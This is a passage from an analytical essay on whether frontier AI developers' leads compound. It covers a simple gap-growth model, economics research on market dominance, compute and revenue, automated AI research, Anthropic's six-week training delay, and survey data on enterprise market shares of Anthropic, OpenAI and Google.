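Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, an advantage that followers may be unable to copy. Developers of open-weight models often see none of this feedback because users run the models on their own computers or through other companies.

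### Models the public cannot use

Most public comparisons measure from a model's release, but its developer has had it for longer. If a laboratory uses a model internally for two months before release and a follower matches it four months after release, the follower has matched it six months after the laboratory began using it. Followers also hold models back, though some of the known delays are short. Zhipu withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing, and Moonshot took about a month to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

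The leading laboratories sometimes restrict a model for much longer. From April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations that defend software against attack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Restricting a model also keeps its outputs from anyone who might distil them.

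CAISI was able to test Mythos Preview, so its results offer a rare comparison of the gap with and without a restricted model. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21%. GPT-5.5, the best of the generally available models that CAISI compared, scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the gap, from 20 points to 36. On PortBench, though, it scored only two points higher than GPT-5.5, and on the hacking challenges it scored lower, so the gap between public models was about right for those tests.

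In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities like those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and their post criticises Zhipu for releasing the model without effective safeguards. Whether a model has matched a restricted one also depends on the test. In developers' scores at GLM-5.3's launch, as reported by eWeek, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities (84.5% to 83.8%) but trailed it on ExploitBench (54.4% to 78%).

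By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

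## Does being ahead make it easier to stay ahead?

A lead compounds when it makes the next lead larger or easier to win. Rivals' copying works in the opposite direction, and a simple rule combines the two:

next gap = (1 + feedback − imitation) × present gap.

The gap is the leader's advantage, measured in months of progress at a fixed pace so that a month always means the same amount of capability. Feedback is the fraction of the gap that the leader adds in each generation of models because it is ahead. For example, its better model may have brought in more money for chips. Imitation is the fraction of the gap that rivals close over the same period by reading, hiring and distilling.

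Suppose a developer leads by six months and imitation is 0.4 per generation.

| Generations later | Gap if feedback is 0.2 | Gap if feedback is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 1 | 4.8 months | 6.6 months |
| 2 | 3.8 months | 7.3 months |
| 4 | 2.5 months | 8.8 months |
| 6 | 1.6 months | 10.6 months |

The lead grows if feedback is above 0.4 and fades if it is below. Nobody has directly measured the feedback or the threshold, and a modest error in either can reverse the forecast.

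Suppose chance breakthroughs also widen or narrow the gap in each generation, with a standard deviation of two months. After six generations, the original leader would still be ahead about 69% of the time with feedback of 0.2, and about 95% of the time with feedback of 0.5.

Open-weight models have stayed several months behind the frontier for years. This steady gap might mean that feedback and imitation roughly cancel out, but it could also arise without feedback, so it isn't evidence that leads compound. For example, if the leader gained two months in every generation for reasons unrelated to its lead, and imitation closed 40% of the existing gap each generation, the gap would settle at five months.

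### When leaders invest more than followers

Susan Athey and Armin Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and Market Dominance*, asked when a firm with lower costs or a better product will extend its lead by investing. The basic reason it might is that an improvement is worth more to a firm that sells more. Suppose 700,000 customers use the leader's model, 300,000 use the runner-up's, and each customer would pay an extra $100 a year for one more point of quality. That point is worth up to $70 million a year to the leader and $30 million to the runner-up. If it costs either firm $50 million a year, only the leader will buy it, and its lead will grow.

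Athey and Schmutzler also identified forces that can reverse this result. The leader's investments may be less effective than the follower's. If copying lets the follower add a point for $20 million, both companies will invest and the gap will stay the same. The leader's advantage can also weaken when firms care enough about distant profits.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, modelled two firms that are either level or one step apart. A leader can't get two steps ahead, because the follower gets the older step free as soon as the leader takes a new one. The leader therefore does no research. Two level firms each put in research effort of

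√(h² + 2Δπ) − h,

where π is a leader's profit, h is how easily a follower can copy, and Δ is how hard level firms compete. Δ is 0.5 if they share the market peacefully and 1 if a price war leaves them with nothing.

With π at 1 and h at 0.1, a price war raises level firms' research effort from 0.90 to 1.32, because getting ahead is the only way to earn a profit. It lowers a follower's effort from 0.68 to 0.52, because catching up would only bring it into the price war. Easier copying weakens the incentive to get ahead, so if h rises to 0.5, level firms' effort in a price war falls to 1.00.

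The researchers then compared the model with patents held by British companies from 1973 to 1994. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, and the pattern was stronger in industries where firms were closely matched. The leading AI laboratories are closely matched and under pressure on price, so the model fits their heavy spending. Under the model, a laboratory one step behind would also try less hard to catch up, but a patient investor or a government may keep funding it anyway.

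A follower can overtake the leader in one move when a new method matters more than the advantages built up with the old one, a possibility that neither paper's basic mechanism includes. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, describes a possible case in Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and OpenAI took the lead. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor about a year later, in late 2025, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI despite OpenAI's head start.

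### Money for chips

Revenue from a better model can pay for the computing that goes into the next one. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 1.7 times OpenAI's. In the "meek models" comparison, the effective computing of a developer that keeps increasing its budget grows about 14-fold each year. At that rate, a rival with half the computing power reaches the leader's current level about three months later, and a developer with 1.7 times its rival's computing power leads by about two and a half months.

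If the leader always spends twice as much as its rival on computing, the resulting lead stays at three months. The lead grows only if that ratio grows, so a company that uses higher revenue to keep outspending its rival by the same ratio is not compounding its lead in the rule's sense.

Rivals can also fund AI development with money that doesn't come from selling AI. Investors have covered OpenAI's losses, and Google can pay for AI out of its advertising profits. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a model in third place on a leading chatbot ranking within 17 months. They take this to suggest that anyone willing to spend enough could still compete.

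They also worry that training costs are rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. In 2024 it was unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster, but the market has since grown faster. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or roughly 14-fold in three years. The whole generative AI market was worth about $3 billion in 2023, while Anthropic and OpenAI alone took in about $27 billion in one quarter of 2026, an annual rate about 36 times as high. The two revenue figures don't cover quite the same things, and laboratories spend far more on research than on the final training run, but market growth has so far left room for several developers.

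Extra money also buys less of a lead if better methods matter more than larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform that many operations in about a month. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. On this account, a richer laboratory mainly gets to run more experiments, and rivals can copy what it learns from them more easily than they can copy a data centre.

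### Customers use the same chips

A leader with many customers has to use chips to serve them, and those chips can't run experiments at the same time. Suppose two developers have 100,000 chips each. If the leader needs 60,000 for customers and its rival needs 20,000, the rival has twice as many left for research.

Serving customers slows the leader's research only while the leader can't get more chips. In the first half of 2026, only about a fifth of Anthropic's combined computing spending on customers and research went to serving customers, and each dollar spent on serving them brought in nearly $7 of revenue. Taking a chip away from research to serve customers this month can therefore pay for several chips next year, if suppliers can deliver them. Over a few years, having more customers should help the leader's research.

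A developer can protect its research by raising prices or capping customers' use, as Anthropic did at peak hours in the spring. Rivals can then win those customers, so the leader has to give up some research or some sales.

Research agents add to the conflict because they use the same models as customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research and development computing in one week of July. At that share, AI-driven research would have cost about $1.2 billion over the first half of the year, or half of what Anthropic spent serving customers. The true figure was probably lower, because AI did less of the research in the early months. If research agents keep improving, a developer will have more reason to keep chips for its own use, particularly when its customers pay low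 prices.

### Learning from users

A leader can also learn from its users, as Google did in search. Korinek and Vipra think AI models have a similar feedback loop. They think economies of scale and users' inertia could also help tip the market towards one or two companies, as happened with online platforms after years of losses and fierce competition. But they consider network effects much weaker for AI than for platforms, because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. They also say user data is not the main source of improvement in the models.

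*Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, 2023) distinguishes learning across users from learning about one user. A search engine that learns which results people click improves for everyone, while an assistant that learns how one lawyer likes a contract drafted improves only for that lawyer. Only learning across users gives a developer with more customers a better product for new buyers. Learning about one user makes that user less likely to leave.

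The value of learning across users also depends on how soon extra data stops helping. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020), Hagiu and Wright give the example of a smart thermostat, which needs only a few days to learn a household's habits. A company with a million customers therefore has little advantage over one with ten thousand. Search engines keep learning for much longer because people keep typing rare queries. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 result by the economist Joshua Gans that learning can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough, because that firm still has the most to gain.

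AI models probably learn quickly from ordinary chats and slowly from rare, difficult work. Customers pay a premium for frontier models to do the difficult work, but that is also the work that business contracts most often stop developers from training on.

Reinforcement learning lets followers improve their models without data from customers. A developer can build a practice environment, such as a copy of a software project with a bug in it and a set of automatic tests. The model tries to fix the bug thousands of times and learns from the attempts that pass. This takes engineers and chips. Korinek and Vipra write that simulated environments and synthetic data effectively replace data with compute. If most progress comes from such environments, a developer with few users but plenty of chips can keep up.

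Usage data helps a developer decide what to build, even if the model never trains on it. A company whose coding agent fails on 5,000 real projects a day can see which kinds of failure are common and build training environments around them. A follower has to guess or pay experts to identify them. This might save the leader some time, though no public evidence shows how much.

### Researchers

Leading laboratories can attract researchers because they have the chips. Korinek and Vipra report that laboratories use access to compute as a recruiting tool, that researchers gain from working near one another, and that new companies often have to pay a premium to hire people away. Reputation can help too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic recruited joined because of particular responsible practices, and that he asks them to give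 that reason to the companies they turned down.

But the same concentration of talent can produce rivals. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in March 2024 it briefly held the top place on the chatbot ranking. In the gap rule, hiring by the leader adds to feedback, and each departure to a competitor adds to imitation. It is hard to tell which effect is larger. Judging by pay for top researchers, leading laboratories seem to spend a lot to stop people leaving.

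### AI that does AI research

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that ordinary digital markets lack. A laboratory with a better internal model can use it to write code, design experiments and analyse results, and so develop the next model faster. If further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly, the leader moves further ahead with each new model. The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human help.

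Whether AI-driven research keeps speeding up depends on how quickly progress gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling in efficiency then takes 80% as long as the last if it requires 1.6 times as much research, but 125% as long if it requires 2.5 times as much.

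If a rival follows exactly the same path six months behind, and the leader's first doubling took six months, the leader starts one doubling ahead. In the case where progress speeds up, the gap has grown to two and a half doublings by the time the leader has made six, and the leader's software is nearly six times as efficient as the rival's. In the case where progress slows down, the gap has shrunk to a third of a doubling. The rival is six months behind in both cases, but those six months contain much more progress when the pace is increasing.

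This is why a small lead could matter far more during rapid automation than it has until now. It also means the leader can pull away in capability without any secret advantage, because a rival that repeats each of the leader's steps six months later still falls further behind.

There are three main objections. The first is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, so without more chips, a thousand more AI researchers would mostly be waiting to run experiments. The second is that the easiest improvements come first, which makes slower progress more likely. The third is that rivals learn the leader's ideas. They can then skip the leader's failed experiments, and the faster the leader moves, the more there is to copy.

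### What the 2026 evidence shows

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The increase is more striking than the level, because even if Claude had done its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the real effect could be larger. But Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, and outsiders can't easily check the ratings.

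METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop it. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year.

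These estimates allow a rough guess at feedback. The capability gap with a rival six months behind on the same path grows in proportion to the pace of progress. If AI had steadily raised the pace by 50% over a year, the gap would grow by about 22% in a six-month generation, and if AI had doubled the pace, by about 41%. Feedback from research automation alone might therefore be between 0.2 and 0.4. If imitation is 0.4, that is near the point where a lead stops fading. This range assumes the acceleration is gradual and continues. If the pace rose in a single jump, the gap would widen once and then stop growing.

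Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which suggests the company believes it has methods that rivals lack and could use. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

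The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI had a similar jump in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to do much research, so Anthropic's jump could be the same change in training arriving later. Epoch AI found that the 2024 acceleration coincided with more reinforcement learning and with models that reason before answering. It found no acceleration on an index based on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused reinforcement learning on that kind of task. If nostalgebraist is right, we can learn little about AI doing research from Anthropic's faster progress, which other developers could copy.

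### OpenAI's sudden improvement

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed data on how fast a laboratory is progressing. The data cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how unsure the model is about the next token. A perplexity of four means it is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss.

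OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a sample of its own code held out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as computing power grows, would lead us to expect a slowdown.

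AI research assistants could explain the change, but so could a backlog of human work. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it had not yet put into larger runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this explanation. He also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the sharp bend might be a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

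Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with reinforcement learning responsible for much of the difference (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Broad capability indices didn't rise faster when OpenAI's loss began improving faster. METR's researchers have since hypothesized that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

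Whatever caused the jump, it counts against the view that leads compound. On gw's account, OpenAI let one part of its research stall for two years and then recovered within months, so the stall did not leave it permanently behind. But OpenAI had plenty of money, chips and researchers throughout, so its recovery is weak evidence of what a smaller laboratory could do.

OpenAI published the data even though, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote, they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Korinek and Vipra say that most laboratories shared their findings on model design quite freely until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Greater secrecy since then has probably reduced imitation, though not enough to stop rivals from following within months. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could weaken the intelligence feedback loop by requiring companies to share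 research results again.

### What does a six-week delay cost?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main reasons were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

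The AI Futures Project's estimate is very different. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The estimates differ so much because researchers can keep testing ideas while the training run waits, and the later run benefits from what they learn. If the computing needed for a model of fixed quality halves every eight months, a run that starts six weeks later needs about 11% less computing. The chips meant for pretraining can also do other work in the meantime.

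Amodei's second measure targets the feedback loop. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid automation would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, so it has a stake in showing that small delays achieve little.

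| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait on every improvement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In this model, delaying one training run sets a developer back far less than slowing the feedback loop at every step. The gap rule would lead us to expect this, since a one-time loss changes the gap once, while a change in feedback affects every later generation.

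A six-week delay could still hurt sales substantially, because the leading companies are so close together and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in nearly $8 billion in six weeks. If the next model would have raised that by a tenth, the delay would cost nearly $800 million. Some customers who try a rival in the meantime may also not return.

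The delay won't be a clean test of either estimate. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the company would have done otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another said that OpenAI had slowed by about as much in the autumn because of safety problems. If both leaders lost the same amount of time, neither lost ground to the other, and the companies behind them gained on both.

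## Has one company kept the lead in AI for software work?

A small lead in AI should be easier to keep in software development than almost anywhere else, because engineers can judge a tool for themselves, automatic tests show whether its code works, and many buyers pay extra for the best agent. Coding is also the largest AI application that businesses pay for. Menlo Ventures estimates that by September 2026 companies were spending $34 billion a year on AI coding tools, out of $77.3 billion on all AI applications. According to 岳, they were spending only $1.2 billion on marketing tools and $0.9 billion on human resources tools, and AI sales have grown more slowly in work that depends on subjective judgement.

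Anthropic has had the strongest position in coding since mid-2024. But developers have changed their preferred tools twice in that time, and the main spending figures come from an Anthropic investor.

### Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code

Microsoft's GitHub Copilot was the first major AI coding assistant. *2025*, the previous edition of Menlo's annual survey (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), describes how the editor Cursor took a large share of the market from Copilot. Cursor added features faster, such as changing several files at once. It also worked with models from any developer, so its users could switch to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as soon as it came out in June 2024, while Copilot's users had to wait for Microsoft to make a deal.

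Anthropic led the rankings of coding models for 18 months, starting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat its rivals on most major tests in November 2025 but trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at fixing bugs in existing software. Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, a week later. By December, Tully and colleagues estimated Anthropic's share of the coding market at 54%, up from 42% six months earlier, and OpenAI's at 21%.

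The lead in quality was harder to see in 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models each beat the other on some of the US government's coding tests.

Meanwhile, the model developers had begun selling their own coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together took in about $1 billion in 2025, less than a quarter of what businesses spent on AI coding. By September 2026 they were taking in $24 billion a year, about 70% of the total. Sales of other coding tools nearly tripled over the same period, to $10 billion. Some of that money goes to the model developers, because companies like Cursor buy models from them.

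### Where the $34 billion figure comes from

The polling company Morning Consult ran Menlo's survey between 8 and 26 September 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that the people surveyed oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending, and that Menlo combined their answers with its own bottom-up estimate of the market. The $34 billion estimate of worldwide spending therefore relies partly on the answers of nearly 400 Americans.

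Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published the figures on 3 November, about two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. It stood to gain if the company's market looked large and its position looked secure.

Company accounts allow a rough check on Menlo's estimate that businesses spend $122.7 billion a year with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion equals $68 billion a year, of which about 80%, or $54 billion, comes from businesses. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue that quarter and says more than half came from businesses, which equals at least $20 billion a year. That leaves up to $48 billion for Google, a lot for a company with 9% of API spending. Part of the gap arises because Menlo's figure is a September rate and revenue grew during the quarter, and Google also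 sells much of its AI inside other products, but Menlo's totals may still be too high.

Menlo's main findings also don't split the $24 billion between Claude Code and Codex. Rojas says one of the two has pulled far ahead but gives no figures for either. If each had 35% of the coding market, together they would add 2,450 points to its HHI. With shares of 60% and 10%, they would add 3,700. The market would be highly concentrated in both cases, but one company would dominate it only in the second.

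a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* found that GitHub Copilot still led in coding among large companies, and that 65% of them preferred established suppliers when they had the choice. But Menlo, another investor, estimates that newer AI companies get 96% of coding spending, which would leave about $1.4 billion for Microsoft and other established firms. Both findings could be right if many large companies hold cheap Copilot licences but spend most of their coding budget on other agents.

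### Who leads among businesses in general?

OpenAI was the clear leader in 2023. Tully and colleagues estimate that it had 50% of business spending on model APIs that year, while Anthropic had 12% and Google 7%. Anthropic's share doubled to 24% by 2024. In August 2025, BigDATAwire (2025) reported a Menlo survey of 150 technical leaders in which Anthropic had taken first place and OpenAI had fallen to 25%. By the end of 2025 Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, and by September 2026 the shares were 55%, 31% and 9%.

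Menlo estimated these shares by asking businesses how much of their AI work each model did, not by adding up invoices. It gave more weight to bigger users and compared the results with published accounts. A company that uses Claude for most of its AI work therefore counts towards Anthropic's share even if it has negotiated a large discount.

The payments company Ramp instead counts the businesses that pay for AI. A firm counts as a user if it made any payment for AI during the month, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a million-dollar contract (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). OpenAI led on this measure until the spring of 2026. In October 2025, 35.8% of businesses paid OpenAI and 14.3% paid Anthropic (Ramp, *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*). By February, when the two competed for a business buying AI for the first time, Anthropic won about 70% of the time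 (VentureBeat, *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*). In April, Anthropic moved ahead, with 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3% (Ramp, *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*).

*OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Ramp put Anthropic's share at 41% and OpenAI's at 39% in May. Both companies had gained about seven points in one month, just after OpenAI had lost nearly three. Ramp may have changed how it counts, so comparing the two companies in the same month is safer than comparing either with its own earlier share.

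### OpenAI's partial recovery

In August 2026, Kitson reported that OpenAI was again growing faster than Anthropic. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian suggested that developers liked OpenAI's newest products, while high prices and strict rules on storing data had held back Anthropic's top model, Fable. Anthropic had told users that it would keep their data for 30 days.

The full figures for August showed no such recovery in the number of customers. According to Ramp, Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 0.34 points to 43.8% and OpenAI's by 0.09 points to 39.8%. But spending on OpenAI's tokens grew slightly faster than spending on Anthropic's in October.

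OpenAI's share of API spending also rose by four points between Menlo's 2025 and 2026 surveys. Anthropic's rose by 15 points, while Google and the smaller developers lost share. OpenAI has therefore stopped its decline among businesses but has not closed the gap with Anthropic.

Anthropic quickly overtook OpenAI in total revenue. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that Anthropic ended 2025 with revenue of $9 billion a year, while OpenAI was already earning $13 billion a year that August. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and by the third quarter it was about 1.7 times OpenAI's. Pejic writes that both companies are now growing by roughly 50% a quarter. If that continued, the ratio would stay the same but the gap in dollars would widen.

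Anthropic's November share offering and a private share sale together raised $107 billion, according to Pejic, who argues that this money will protect the company's lead. Anthropic had returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, though a far smaller one than OpenAI's, so its lead still doesn't reliably make it profitable.

### Why the rankings disagree

Two surveys ranked OpenAI first well after Menlo had ranked Anthropic ahead. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* reports that Enterprise Technology Research surveyed about 500 large organisations on which models they used and planned to keep using. In March 2026, 56% named OpenAI and 48% named Claude. A year earlier, OpenAI had led by 41 points.

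Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey about the software that businesses use to build and run their own agents. Of 162 businesses that named a main platform, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. The sample is small, but the 22-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is too large to put down to chance.

| What was counted | Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
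|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated API spending (Tully and colleagues) | 2023 | 50% | 12% |
| Estimated API spending (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | 31% | 55% |
| Businesses that paid anything (Ramp) | October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| Businesses that paid anything (Kharazian) | October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| Organisations using it and planning to continue (SaaStr) | March 2026 | 56% | 48% |
| Main platform for building agents (Marshall) | August 2026 | 33% | 11% |
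| Total company revenue (Pejic) | Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |

Anthropic's lead is much larger in dollars than in customers. In October 2026, about 10% more businesses paid Anthropic than paid OpenAI, but Anthropic's share of API spending was nearly 80% higher. If the two samples are comparable, Anthropic's average business customer spends about 60% more than OpenAI's. So Anthropic probably depends even more than OpenAI on heavy users, and losing some of them would quickly shrink its lead.

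Many businesses also pay both companies. The two October shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6%, or half of those that paid for any, must have paid both. The overlap was 16% when Kharazian wrote about it in *Anthropic's breakout month*, up from 8% a year earlier. He suggested that different teams might prefer different models, or that businesses might be trying a second supplier before settling on one. If they were about to settle, the overlap should have started to shrink. So far it has grown, though the possible change in Ramp's counting may exaggerate the increase.

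A firm that pays two companies may still use one far more than the other. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model.

### How long does a leading model stay on top?

Demirer and colleagues tracked each model's share of the tokens used on OpenRouter. The leading model typically held first place for only a few months. The ten most used models in December 2025 had 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier.

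The leading developer also changed during 2025, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each holding the largest share of tokens on OpenRouter at some point. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most businesses, so leaders in the wider market probably couldn't change much faster than this.

The lead in capability has also changed hands more often over time. In Demirer and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each had the highest capability score for about a year. From spring 2024, the lead passed between several developers and was usually small.

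A company can keep its lead while its models are replaced. According to Ramp's figures for July 2026, reproduced in Willison (2026), spending on Opus 4.8 was more than three times spending on any other Claude model. Spending on Sonnet 4.5, the strongest coding model for part of the previous autumn, was less than a twentieth of spending on Opus 4.8. Anthropic's lead among businesses is a series of short leads, each of which it had to win with a new model.

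The essay *Leaderbored* argues that the structure of the business causes these changes of leader, because the leader has to use scarce chips to serve its customers while its rivals train better models. It cites OpenAI's dominance in 2023 and 2024, followed by Google's rise, Anthropic's rise with Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's return with GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026.

Sales have followed this cycle only loosely. After GPT-5.5 came out, Anthropic's lead in the number of paying businesses grew from two points in April to four in October. Its revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, when its models were weaker relative to rivals', but it stayed well ahead. Developers' opinions seem to change faster than companies' spending, which gives a leader some time to respond.

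New competitors can still gain customers. Kharazian reports that 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in October, up from 4.1% a month earlier. Anthropic had 7.9% in April 2025, a year before it passed OpenAI. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to create a three-way race and push prices down, because it has a strong coding product and ample computing power. One month of rapid growth is weak evidence for that forecast.

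### Is the market becoming more concentrated?

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, fell from 4,558 for AI models in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. This is equivalent to going from about two equal-sized competitors to nearly five. In Du's figures, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that regulators have less reason to step in.

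In Menlo's estimates of API spending, by contrast, concentration rose between 2023 and 2026. The squared shares of the three largest companies add up to 2,693 for 2023, 2,770 for 2025 and 4,067 for 2026. These figures are minimums for the concentration index because they leave out smaller developers, but even if one company had held the entire remainder in 2023, that year's index would have been only 3,654.

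Du's estimate is hard to rely on because it uses a proxy for market share that the paper doesn't describe. The paper's data cover the prices of 318 models, the training costs and other features of several thousand models, and 62 historical prices that Du checked by hand. They don't include sales, and Du acknowledges having no transaction data.

DeepSeek's 13% share suggests that Du's proxy is closer to use than to spending. In Menlo's survey, open-weight models account for 4% of what American businesses spend on models, and DeepSeek accounts for 15% of that, or 0.6% of the total. DeepSeek's share of worldwide use is certainly larger. Cheap models can spread use across more developers while spending, which pays for the next frontier model, becomes more concentrated.

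Du's conclusion also depends on an old threshold. The paper's cutoff for a highly concentrated market is an index above 2,500, which puts early 2026 in the moderate range. US agencies now use 1,800, so the market would still count as highly concentrated on Du's figures. The index's decline has also slowed, from 1,343 points in the first year of Du's series to 925 in the second and 204 in the third.

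The lead has changed hands within a small group. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 69% of API spending in 2023, 88% in 2025 and 95% in 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies making open-weight models on OpenRouter reached 75 by December 2025, while the number making closed models had stayed at ten since April.

The market is somewhere between a monopoly and open competition. A business that dislikes Anthropic's prices has at least one good alternative. But a new developer would need to raise a great deal of money to join the leaders, and so far the three largest have lost customers mainly to one another.

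### What held Windows and Google in place

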